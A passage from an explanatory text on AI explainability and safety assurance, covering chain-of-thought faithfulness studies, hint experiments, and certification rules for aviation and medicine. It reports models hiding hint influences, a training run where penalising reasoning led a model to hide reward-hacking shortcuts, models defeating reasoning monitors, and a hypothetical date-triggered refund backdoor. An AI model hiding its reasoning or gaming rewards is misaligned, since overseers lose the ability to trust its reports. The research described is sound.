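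The stated reason may instead be a justification for a decision the agent had already reached. In that case, the customer's rude tone led to the denial, and the agent then wrote a respectable reason that fit it. A polite message would have changed the decision, but a more recent order would not have. The justification can still appear before the decision in the text, because the network may have been heading for a denial before it generated any words.

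A model's written reasoning may help produce its answer or justify one it already favoured. Wan and colleagues looked for signs of justification in three small models by estimating which answer each favoured before it reasoned, using the probabilities it gave each option when answering directly. When Mistral-7B strongly favoured an option on common-sense questions, its reasoning was shorter, concentrated on that option, and was more likely to end at the same answer. Reasoning did not help it on these questions, where it scored 69.0% with reasoning and 71.1% without. On mathematical problems, reasoning raised its score from 21.7% to 34.3%, and another model's from 24.4% to 52.8%. These gains suggest that written steps contribute more to the answer in mathematics, where the model has to work the answer out. These are correlations in models far weaker than current ones, but they show that the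 role of the text can vary with the task.

### Slipping a hint into the question

Researchers can test for undisclosed influences by planting one. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated a four-step experiment that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2025.

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence claiming that a Stanford professor believes it is correct.
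3. Keep the cases in which the answer changed to the option in the hint.
4. Count how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the reasoning.

In Anthropic's experiment, according to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases, and DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model, in 39%. Young tested 12 open models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Depending on the model, the hints changed the answer in 20% to 45% of runs. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of 10,276 cases, or 69.7%, with a range from 39.7% for one model to 89.9% for another. The size of the model explained little of the difference. The kind of hint mattered more:

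| What the hint claimed about the wrong option | Cases where the answer changed to it | Share that acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose it in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes it is correct | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list it as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| It comes from an answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

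The models most often left out the social influences, such as an expert's opinion or an earlier answer attributed to the model. A customer who claims to be a lawyer could influence a support agent in the same way.

The rates at which models acknowledge hints depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's experiment and 74.8% in Young's, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Even on the same 10,276 cases, a second way of judging gave 82.6%. For the professor hint, the two methods gave 53.9% and 97.3%. The higher figure comes from a method that first searched for phrases such as "professor believes" and counted any match. The lower one comes from a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. Reasoning that mentions the professor but claims to reach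 the same option independently could therefore count as acknowledgment only under the phrase search.

Some of the changed answers may also have nothing to do with the hint. Young set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seed, but a hosted model's answers can still vary, and Young ran each question only once without a hint. The sixth kind of hint just moved the wrong option to the top of the list, and only 186 answers changed to that option, which gives a rough idea of how many changes were accidental. If 186 of the 650 cases in the table's first row were also accidents, and none of those mentioned the hint, the disclosure rate among the other 464 would be about 50%, not 35.5%. About half the influences would still be undisclosed.

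Many products show users the final answer but hide or shorten the reasoning before it. In a rough keyword count, words about the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

### When silence is not a false account

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that a model can leave out a hint without giving a false account. A few sentences cannot list everything that influenced a computation spread across a whole network, so accurate stated reasoning may still be incomplete.

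Researchers ran the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the answers changed by the hint as unfaithful. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots and had the model answer again. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had contributed to those answers even though it did not mention the hint.

Their next test separates two routes by which a hint can change an answer. Let p be the probability of the hinted option:

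direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written under the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

Suppose p is 0.10 with no hint and the original reasoning. Adding the hint but keeping that reasoning raises p to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Leaving out the hint but pasting in the reasoning the model wrote with the hint present raises p from 0.10 to 0.60, an indirect effect of 0.50. In this case, most of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning text, even if the text never mentions the hint.

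With the professor hint, the indirect effect was statistically clear in all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when attached data gave the answer outright, as it would be if the model took the answer from the data and wrote a justification afterwards. The indirect effect was generally larger when the hint was subtler, with black squares marking the suggested option.

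These results weaken the claim that a model's stated reasoning has no effect on its answer, but they are less useful for finding hidden influences. If a professor's opinion led the model to write a one-sided argument, and that argument led it to the wrong option, then the text did cause the answer. But a supervisor who read the text would not learn that the professor's opinion had led to the argument.

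Zaman and Srivastava also asked whether the hint would surface if the model wrote its reasoning many times. They generated 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies mentions the hint:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of replies that changed to the hinted option, and c is the number of those that mention the hint. For the professor hint, one model came close to 0.9 with 16 replies, while the other two small models stayed below 0.5. Extra replies made little difference for the attached-data and black-squares hints. The researchers take this contrast as a sign that much of the failure to mention the professor hint comes from incomplete explanations.

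However, the value can be high even when few replies mention the hint. If 16 of 128 replies mention it, the formula gives 0.90 for a set of 16 replies, but a user who sees one reply has a one-in-eight chance of reading about the hint. The difference between hints could also arise if models occasionally mention a professor but almost never mention attached data. An engineer investigating a particular failure can use the method by generating many replies and reading them all.

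### Experts who read the reasoning

A user usually has one reply and wants to know whether to believe the reasons it gives. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 pieces of reasoning from four language models, on logic, factual questions, mathematics and biology. The experts, who agreed closely, marked reasoning as unfaithful if it seemed to work backwards from an answer or if its steps did not connect with the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

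| | Faithful reasoning | Unfaithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these counts, the experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of the correct answers and 52% of the wrong ones. A correct answer is therefore only weak evidence that the reasoning given with it is faithful. A more accurate model does not necessarily give more faithful reasoning either. On the mathematics questions, one small model scored 88.6% with 26.0% unfaithful reasoning, while another scored 75.3% with 22.0%.

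Shen and colleagues acknowledge a serious limit of the labels. Nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly, so the experts judged by visible signs. They would probably pass a smooth justification with no missing steps, such as the agent's sentence about the 30-day limit, but might fail a clumsy by-product with a skipped step. The counts are therefore closer to a measure of coherence than of faithfulness, and the experts' close agreement does not settle which they were measuring. The team also tested eleven automatic detectors against the labels and found detection harder in knowledge-dependent fields and for more advanced models.

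### A training run that penalised the reasoning

Reading a model's reasoning can expose reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For example, a coding model might write a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected results. Models sometimes mention such plans in their reasoning, so a developer might be tempted to penalise them for mentioning the plans.

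Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a monitor that counted them would have shown a large improvement, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4% during training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

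A calculation shows why training can have this effect. Suppose a solution that passes the tests earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The model loses 0.5 points whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

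Training favours the silent shortcut because it earns the most. Raising the penalty to 0.8 would make the open shortcut worse than an honest attempt, but the silent one would still earn 1.0. The penalty would reduce shortcuts only if it depended on the solution, for example through extra tests that the shortcut fails.

Before the penalty, the wording of the reasoning was useful evidence because the training reward did not depend on it. Once the reward did, the wording partly reflected what avoids the penalty. Optimising an explanation can therefore spoil it as evidence, even if the developer does not intend it. The same risk arises if developers train models to mention hints. Zaman and Srivastava advise against optimising for such toy cases, because a model could learn to report planted hints and still leave out the influences that matter in use.

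Google avoids training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning, according to a passage from the report that thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Monitoring may still become less reliable, and thezvi names indirect pressure as one possible contributor. For instance, the same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training that rewards polished answers could change the reasoning too. Thezvi also notes that Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. This drop in performance gives some protection, because it suggests that Argon relies partly on its written reasoning to solve hard tasks.

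The protection weakens as models need fewer written steps. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text more accurately are better at reasoning without writing anything down, as are models with some changes in network design. It also found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easily people can monitor a model, but OpenAI expects monitoring to become harder as models advance. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

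### What an intervention on internal parts can show

A model may compute something without writing it down, so researchers also look at its activations, the numbers each layer passes on as it processes a token. A simple tool called the logit lens converts activations from a middle layer into scores for words, using the step that the network normally applies only after its last layer.

Zaman and Srivastava applied the logit lens to reasoning that never mentioned the professor and found words related to the hint among the five highest-scoring words inside the network. These words tended to appear near the word "answer", at transition words such as "however", and at the numbers that begin each step. The finding shows only that information about the hint was present, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its answer.

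To find out whether a part of the network produces a behaviour, researchers have to change that part. A standard experiment works as follows:

1. Run the model on a question with the hint, and store the activations of one part.
2. Run it on the same question without the hint.
3. Run it again without the hint, but overwrite that part's activations with the stored ones.
4. Compare the probability of the hinted option in the three runs.

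Suppose the probability is 0.60 with the hint, 0.10 without it and 0.50 after the overwriting. The question in the third run contains no hint, so the rise from 0.10 to 0.50 can only come from what the researchers put into that part. The part therefore accounts for 0.40 of the 0.50 rise that the hint produces on this question.

A language model's stated reason is another output, so it cannot provide evidence of what inside the model caused a decision. A support agent could cite the 30-day limit in the same words whether the date or the customer's tone had determined its decision. Editing that sentence would test whether the text affects the decision, but it would not locate an influence that bypasses the text. Intervening on the model's internal state can locate such an influence, even if the agent writes no reasoning.

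Some interventions alter the weights. Zaman and Srivastava made a model unlearn one step of its written reasoning, then checked whether its answer changed when it wrote no reasoning. If the answer changes, the step describes something in the weights that the answer relied on, so the reasoning contains a true reason. With one small Llama model, at least half of the reasoning texts that they could test contained such a step, although none mentioned the hint. A reasoning step can therefore be faithful even if it is a by-product that the model does not need to write.

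Intervening on a model's activations can also reduce the influence of a factor that its stated reasoning omits. Zaman and Srivastava cite work in which researchers found directions in a model's activations (particular combinations of its internal numbers) that represented race and gender and affected its decisions. Changing the activations along those directions reduced the bias.

The results of interventions may not hold beyond the inputs tested, and overwriting activations may put the network in a state that no real input would produce. A null result is hard to interpret because when researchers switch off one part of the network, another may still trigger the denial.

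### Why understanding most neurons is not enough

A neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a simple function to the total. Researchers long considered single neurons poor units of explanation because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. In late 2026, some interpretability researchers argued that neurons are mostly understandable. If they are right, finding the parts of a model that produce a known behaviour should become much easier, because researchers could start from a readable list of what each neuron responds to.

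Proving that a behaviour is absent is a different task. Suppose the support agent's network has 10,000 neurons and researchers have correctly labelled 95% of them. One labelled neuron has the value 1 when the date is after 1 January 2030 and 0 otherwise. Another has the value 1 when the customer asks for a refund. Call their values a and b, and suppose that one of the 500 unlabelled neurons computes

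max(0, a + b − 1)

This equals 1 only when a and b are both 1. If a strong weight connects the neuron to denying refunds, the agent will refuse every refund from 2030 onwards. Every label is correct, tests run with today's date find nothing wrong, and the fault is in one neuron out of 10,000. Labelling 99.9% of the neurons would still leave ten that could contain it.

A defender of partial coverage could reply that engineers can switch off the unlabelled neurons. This is a good reply if the agent still does its job without them, because the engineers can then deploy the reduced network, which removes any fault those neurons computed. If the agent's performance collapses, it depended on those neurons for something nobody has yet identified.

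Labels can also be incomplete. A label usually describes what a neuron mainly responds to, so a neuron labelled "dates" may respond weakly to something else, and many weak responses can add up to a strong effect. Even a complete and correct set of labels would describe the neurons one at a time, while the agent's behaviour depends on how thousands of them combine. A single successful intervention can prove that a mechanism exists, but proving that the agent has no mechanism for refusing refunds requires accounting for every part that could contribute to one, on every input the agent might receive.

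## Explanations as evidence in a safety case

Intervening on a model can prove that a mechanism exists, but safety engineers mostly have to show that something does not happen, such as a collision alarm staying silent before a crash or a hospital system advising doctors to remove a breathing tube too early. Engineers set out their grounds for such claims in a safety case. Step 4 of the argument for explanations concerns the safety case, because the step is that explanations restore the assurance that tests cannot give.

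### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim about a stated use, such as "this collision alarm is acceptably safe on motorways in daylight". Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each one directly. They might begin with the hazards, such as the alarm staying silent before a collision, or sounding for no reason and making the driver brake in traffic. For the first hazard, they might claim that the alarm gives at least two seconds' warning and still works if one sensor fails. Their evidence could be test drives, simulations and trials with a sensor switched off.

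Evidence can be true but irrelevant to the claim it is meant to support. In the earlier alarm example, the Shapley credits were correct, but it was wrong to infer from them that the alarm would still sound without the camera. An engineer who cited them to support the claim about sensor failure would have misled the reviewer. One trial with the camera off would have refuted that claim.

Many engineers draw the argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. Rectangles hold the claims, circles hold the evidence, and a diamond marks a branch that still needs work. A reviewer can see which claim each explanation is supposed to support.

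### Which claims an explanation can support

If a pedestrian detector stops detecting a person after a tester edits the kerb out of the image, the safety team can be confident that the detector relied on an irrelevant cue in that frame. This result refutes any claim that the detector never relies on irrelevant cues. A single heat map that highlights only relevant cues could not establish that claim.

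| Claim in the safety case | What explanations contribute | What would establish the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The detector relied on the kerb in this frame | Direct support | Running the detector with the kerb edited out |
| A medical model's most important inputs make clinical sense | Good support, on average | Review by clinicians and checks on small groups of patients |
| Developers found and repaired a fault | A record of how they found it | A better score on fresh data |
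| The detector never relies on the kerb | A refutation, if any frame shows the cue | A proof for every frame in a stated range |
| The detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 10,000 | Ideas about where to test | About 30,000 labelled tests without a miss |

Step 4 fails for claims that something never happens or happens at a certain rate, which are the claims that testing left open. Engineers can use a hand-written rule to work out what software will do at speeds they never tested, but an explanation of a neural network describes what happens at or near one input. Applying it to other inputs requires assuming that the network treats them the same way, which nobody has shown.

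Conventional testing also relies on assumptions of this kind, but with better reason. A certification expert interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) named two. The "uniformity hypothesis" is that one test can stand for a class of similar inputs, so that a test at 50 kilometres an hour also covers 49 and 51. The "competent programmer hypothesis" is that software written by a capable person does not fail in completely unpredictable ways. Neither carries over to a trained network, because its developers did not write the decision rule and nobody can easily say which inputs the network will treat as similar.

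Explanations can add information about the cases that engineers have already tested, but they do not increase the number of cases covered. For example, if a detector finds a pedestrian only because of the kerb, it passes an ordinary test, while an explanation may reveal the problem.

### How much 300 clean explanations establish

A safety team could try to strengthen the evidence by explaining many cases. Suppose it draws 300 frames at random from the detector's intended conditions, produces a heat map for each, and finds no bad cue. Let p be the true share of frames in which the detector relies on one. The chance of 300 clean frames is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, if the method catches every bad cue. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

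p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

Up to about 1% of frames may still involve a bad cue. At 30 frames a second, that could be about one frame every three seconds.

If the method catches only 60% of bad cues, a random frame raises a flag with probability 0.6p, so the bound rises to 0.0099 / 0.6, or about 1.7%. The team also has to measure that 60%, for instance by planting known cues in 50 test cases and counting how many the method reveals. If it reveals 30, the true rate could still be as low as about 47%, which raises the bound to 2.1%. Planted cues may also be easier to spot than natural ones. If a method's heat maps barely change when researchers randomise the network's weights, its catch rate may be close to zero, and then even a large number of clean maps would be almost no evidence that bad cues are rare.

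Halving the bound roughly doubles the number of explanations needed. The last column of this table is based on ten seconds of computing per explanation, the time one GPU took to explain a borrower's record in the study by Hwang and colleagues.

| Bad cues must be rarer than | Clean explanations needed if the method catches all | Needed if it catches 60% | Computing time at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
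| 1 in 100 | 300 | 500 | 1.4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 14 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 5 million | 1.6 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 5 billion | 1,600 years |

The last row matters because aviation regulators look for a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for a failure that would destroy an airliner. A detector that handles ten frames a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour, so the target for each frame could be stricter. The figure applies to the aircraft's systems, since aviation standards do not assign failure probabilities to software. Engineers instead follow stricter procedures for more critical software, including the tracing of functions to written requirements that Military & Aerospace Electronics describes. This tracing and review matter so much because ordinary testing cannot demonstrate a failure probability as low as one in a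 billion, but a network's opacity disrupts both.

Even a very low rate of bad cues would not establish the failure rate, because a model can also fail without relying on a bad cue. If a model relied on a bad cue in 10 of 1,000 cases and failed in 2 of those, and also failed in 8 of the other 990, removing every bad cue would at best cut the failures from 10 to 8. To estimate how often the detector misses pedestrians, a team would do better to label the 300 frames and count the misses.

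The sample also has to be random. If a dangerous condition such as dense fog occurs in one frame in 1,000, a random sample of 300 frames has a 74% chance (0.999³⁰⁰) of containing none of it, so the team needs a separate sample of foggy frames. If the team finds a bad cue and retrains the detector, it needs a new sample, because the repair was aimed at the original 300 frames and the bound no longer applies to a clean result on them.

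### Taking patients off a ventilator

Jia and colleagues built part of a safety argument around explanations of a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. Doctors who remove the breathing tube too early may have to put it back urgently, and leaving it in too long exposes the patient to complications such as pneumonia. The team's safety requirement was that predictions of readiness be timely.

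The first comparison covered six kinds of model on records from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a patient from one group above a patient from the other, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A convolutional neural network, which looks for local patterns, scored 0.923, while logistic regression, which people can interpret, scored 0.827. A developer needs this kind of evidence to justify an opaque model, and it counts against the general claim that interpretable models are about as accurate on tables of meaningful facts. Opacity alone does not explain the advantage, though, because a plainer neural network, also opaque, scored 0.784.

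The team used explanations for three purposes, starting with the training data. Some patients in the records had gone back on a ventilator within 48 hours, possibly because doctors had removed the tube too early. A model trained on these cases might repeat the mistake. The researchers trained one network with these patients and one without, and their accuracy hardly differed. They then picked a patient about whom the networks disagreed. The network trained without the failed cases correctly predicted that ventilation should continue, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off the ventilator.

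To find out why, the team applied influence functions, which estimate how much each training case pushed a prediction up or down without retraining the network. Of the 15 training cases that harmed this prediction most, three were patients who had gone back on the ventilator. The most influential of these failed cases also did more harm than good overall. The team left the failed cases out of the training data. This was a reasonable decision supported by clinical literature, but the analysis concerned one patient. Comparing the two networks on every patient whose tube came out too early would give stronger evidence. Leaving these cases out may also have a drawback, because the network then has no training examples of patients who looked ready to come off the ventilator but were not.

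The second job was to check whether the model relied on sensible medical factors. The researchers used DeepLIFT, a feature attribution method that compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, in this case an artificial record with the lowest value of every feature. Averaged over the dataset, the five highest-scoring inputs were the patient's level of sedation, the share of oxygen in the supplied air, the ventilator's mode and two measures of airway pressure. Several of these appear in a published checklist for weaning patients off ventilators. Ethnicity, gender and age scored near zero. Such an average can still hide a problem in a small group. If gender scored 0.30 for 2% of patients and zero for everyone else, its average would be 0.006.

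The third job concerned robustness. The team used DiCE, a program that searches for several different counterfactuals, on the record of a 78-year-old woman. The network had rated her 0.93, and any rating above 0.5 means that ventilation should continue. The search found three altered records that brought the rating below 0.5. Two changed five of the 25 inputs and one changed nine. All three included a successful trial of breathing without help, a lower pressure setting and a different ventilator mode, which are plausible signs of recovery. Jia and colleagues took the need for at least five changes as a sign of robustness for this patient. However, the search does not prove that no set of four changes would work.

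The explanations then took their places in the argument:

| Claim | Evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The choice of model weighs accuracy against explainability | Scores of six kinds of model | Supported |
| Training respects the safety requirement | Influence functions | Partly supported; other training choices need evidence |
| The important inputs have a valid clinical link to the outcome | DeepLIFT ranking, medical literature, clinicians' review | Supported |
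| The model is robust | Counterfactuals for one patient | Needs many more patients |
| The data are sound and the software is correct | None in this study | Left open |

The last row includes repeatability. Jia and colleagues require that the software give the same prediction from the same input, but they see no role for explanation methods in showing this. They rely instead on established practices such as formal specifications, measures of how much of the code the tests exercise, and static analysis (examining code without running it). So although they favour explanations as safety evidence, they do not use them to control run-to-run variation, which is the defining feature of non-deterministic software.

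They also warn that their evidence does not justify using the model on patients, which will often require clinical trials. They concluded that explanations are valuable but insufficient after trying to use them, and the gaps are visible in the diagram.

### Fifteen experts on certification

To find out whether practitioners see the same limits, Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 people from Germany, Austria and Switzerland between January and March 2024. All of them knew about explanation methods, AI certification or both. They rated explanations highly for checking whether a model behaves plausibly, finding bias and errors, and understanding data, but poorly for giving assurances about safety.

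The experts disagreed about how certifiers should use explanations. Some expected explanations to matter little, because certifiers can set accuracy thresholds instead and because explanations of complex systems are too intricate or unreliable. Others, especially those who had used explanations successfully, argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, so it should include a method that helps find them early, even if that method produces no numerical score. They still regarded explanations as a small piece of evidence alongside testing, formal verification and human inspection. Neither group thought an explanation was enough to support a claim of safety.

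Two interviewees said that certifiers check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard but have no process for checking whether it is correct. For conventional products, certifiers assume that it is. But an explanation can be wrong even if the manufacturer computed it honestly, because the method can misdescribe the model. Someone must therefore take responsibility for the explanation. If the manufacturer does, it has to guarantee that the explanation is correct, which current methods rarely allow. If the certifier does, its staff need enough expertise to examine how the manufacturer produced each explanation.

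Almost all the interviewees agreed that nobody can truly measure explainability, or that measuring it would at least require studies with users. This makes it hard to write a pass mark into a standard. The evidence from these interviews is modest because the researchers recruited people through their own contacts, and only one of the 15 had the top rating for expertise in both certification and explanation methods. The answers show what informed practitioners believed in early 2024, not how often explanations uncover dangerous faults.

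### What the rules for cars and aircraft ask

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as a camera system misreading an unusual scene. According to Fresz and colleagues, the standard recommends analysing the interpretability of machine-learning software to show that its decisions rest on relevant data rather than artefacts. Developers can use the result as a pass-or-fail criterion in testing.

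Such a criterion can catch a gross fault but will often miss a rare one. Suppose a detector passes if the explanations for 300 randomly chosen frames contain no artefact. A detector that relies on an artefact in one frame in 200 will pass 22% of the time even if the explanation method reveals every instance, and 41% of the time if the method reveals 60% of them.

In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published a concept paper on two levels of AI. Level 1 systems assist people, who make every decision. Level 2 systems can act by themselves while a person oversees and can override them. For both levels, EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

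EASA divides explainability according to who needs the information. Development and post-operational explainability is for engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want details of how the system works. Operational explainability is for pilots and air traffic controllers during their work. For a system that guides an aircraft to the runway from camera images, an engineer may spend a week studying heat maps to find out whether it confuses the runway with a nearby road. A pilot on the approach has seconds, and mainly needs to know whether to trust the guidance at that moment. EASA treats operational explainability as part of human factors and groups the development kind with the assurance of the model.

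On the development side, an applicant has to identify who needs explanations and why, and document the methods chosen. EASA expects the explanations to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between inputs and outputs, detecting leftover bias, and supporting the "absence of unintended behaviours". Detecting bias is a realistic goal, but the methods EASA gives as examples, such as heat maps and local approximations, cannot establish the absence of unintended behaviours, because that is a claim about every input.

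Before explainability, EASA requires "learning assurance", which is planned work to show that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs well on data it has not seen. EASA calls explainability impractical without confidence from that work. This reverses the order in step 4, where explanations supply the assurance that other methods could not.

Several of EASA's explainability objectives concern monitoring and recording rather than explanations in the usual XAI sense. The system should indicate its level of confidence, and check that its inputs stay within the conditions it was designed for and that its outputs and confidence stay within set limits. The applicant must also provide a way to record enough data to reconstruct what happened before an accident. These objectives overlap with what a runtime guard does and, unlike a sample of heat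 maps, apply throughout operation.

EASA also limits the risk by restricting where developers may use machine learning. At first, it will not accept the technology in items at the two highest levels of software criticality for aircraft. It will accept models that learn from unlabelled data only at a low level of criticality. EASA says this is because experience is limited and accepted ways of meeting some difficult objectives do not yet exist.

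### Rules still in preparation at the end of 2026

None of this is yet a settled certification standard. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal that would turn its guidance into detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act and should maintain the current level of safety. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* lists explainability among the proposal's elements and quotes EASA's plan for a second proposal that will connect the general framework to existing aviation rules. In September 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation.

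In June EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, open for comment until 12 August. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, which may operate with a person present only remotely or not at all. Operational explanations would be less useful for Level 3 systems, because there may be nobody able to act on them in time.

In a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggested questions for authorities to ask applicants. Under safety, authorities would ask whether the validation evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and under assurance, how the applicant verified that the model generalises and is robust. Explanations appear only under the human role, next to alerts, training and the ability to override the system. The list is short and introductory, but in it EASA treats explanations as an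 aid to the operator and suggests asking for other evidence of safety.

The European aviation standards body EUROCAE and the American organisation SAE International are developing an industry standard, ED-324, which will also appear as ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* describes it as the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. A consultation on the draft ran from August to mid-September 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from August 2025 by SAE International and EUROCAE gave June 2026 as the publication target. By late October 2026, the page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group responsible, still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

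The delay affects explanations too, because EASA intends to draw on this standard when it completes its accepted ways of meeting the objectives. Supporting documents and a study of reinforcement learning are not due until June 2027. The working group's task description also repeats a common confusion by referring to AI's "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", although a frozen network on fixed hardware can be fully repeatable. If certifiers take the phrase literally, they may ask for evidence about run-to-run variation when the real difficulty is opacity.

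In the United States, the FAA is also still developing guidance. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, both regulators emphasize model validation, transparency and continuous monitoring. Because the FAA's roadmap requires safety assurance for each new version of a learned system, a manufacturer cannot reuse an old explanation without checking that it still holds.

### The case for making explanations routine

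Gigiu's proposal to put explanations into British hospitals' safety documents goes further than any of these rules, and there are good arguments for it. A hospital that buys a system often has little evidence besides the vendor's accuracy figures, which cannot reveal whether a model is right for the wrong reason. Clinicians can recognise an absurd cue in an explanation without training in machine learning. If explanations were optional, vendors with something to hide would be the least likely to provide them.

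Routine records would also allow comparison between versions. Jia and colleagues advise developers to generate explanations again whenever they update a model. If age had almost no importance in the old version but ranks third in the new one, a safety officer has reason to investigate even if accuracy is unchanged. The officer must first rerun the explanations on the old version, because variation in the explanation method could look like a change in the model.

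The main danger is that a committee will see a thick file of plausible heat maps and wrongly conclude that somebody has dealt with a risk. Reviewing the file also leaves clinicians less time for trials or incident reports. Explanations do not measure the run-to-run variation that prompted Gigiu's proposal, so an officer worried about that variation should ask the vendor for the results of repeated runs.

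The proposal becomes defensible if each entry contains only claims that its evidence supports. For example, an officer could write that the vendor explained 300 randomly chosen admissions and found no reliance on ethnicity, that the method had caught 30 of 50 planted cases, and that up to about 2% of admissions could therefore still be affected. The same evidence would not support the entry "Explanations confirm that the model ignores ethnicity". A committee that reads the officer's entry knows what to ask for next, such as a comparison of the model's error rates across ethnic groups.

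## Explanations for the people who supervise the system

Developers also offer explanations to people who supervise a system while it runs, such as a nurse beside a ventilator or a driver in a car that steers itself. EASA's operational explanations serve the same purpose for pilots. The claim is that an operator who sees a system's reasons will catch its errors. It rests on four premises:

1. The reasons are faithful to what the system computed.
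2. The operator can understand them in the time available.
3. The reasons look different when the system is wrong.
4. The operator can act on a doubt, which takes skill, time and the authority to override.

An operator catches an error through an explanation only if all four premises hold. If each held for 80% of errors, independently of the others, the operator would catch 41% of errors this way (0.8⁴). Post-hoc methods often fall short on faithfulness, but even perfect faithfulness would not guarantee the other three premises, which depend on people.

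### An exact explanation and a missed mistake

An interpretable model, such as a simple formula, leaves no doubt about whether its explanation is faithful. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) used such a model in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model. Some saw its formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used two features for some people and eight for others. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

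People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, one of DARPA's goals for explanations. They did not follow its good predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model as a black box. The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model priced it far too high. People who had seen a formula corrected this prediction less than people who had not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels, gave the same result.

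The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at and made them overlook the odd layout. To test this, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In another experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. Those who then saw a formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who had seen a formula in the earlier experiments.

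The participants were laypeople, and a professional valuer would probably notice three bathrooms in a one-bedroom flat. Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from Rudin's argument for interpretable models. A busy user may still miss a bad prediction from a model whose logic an expert could examine at leisure.

### More agreement, right or wrong

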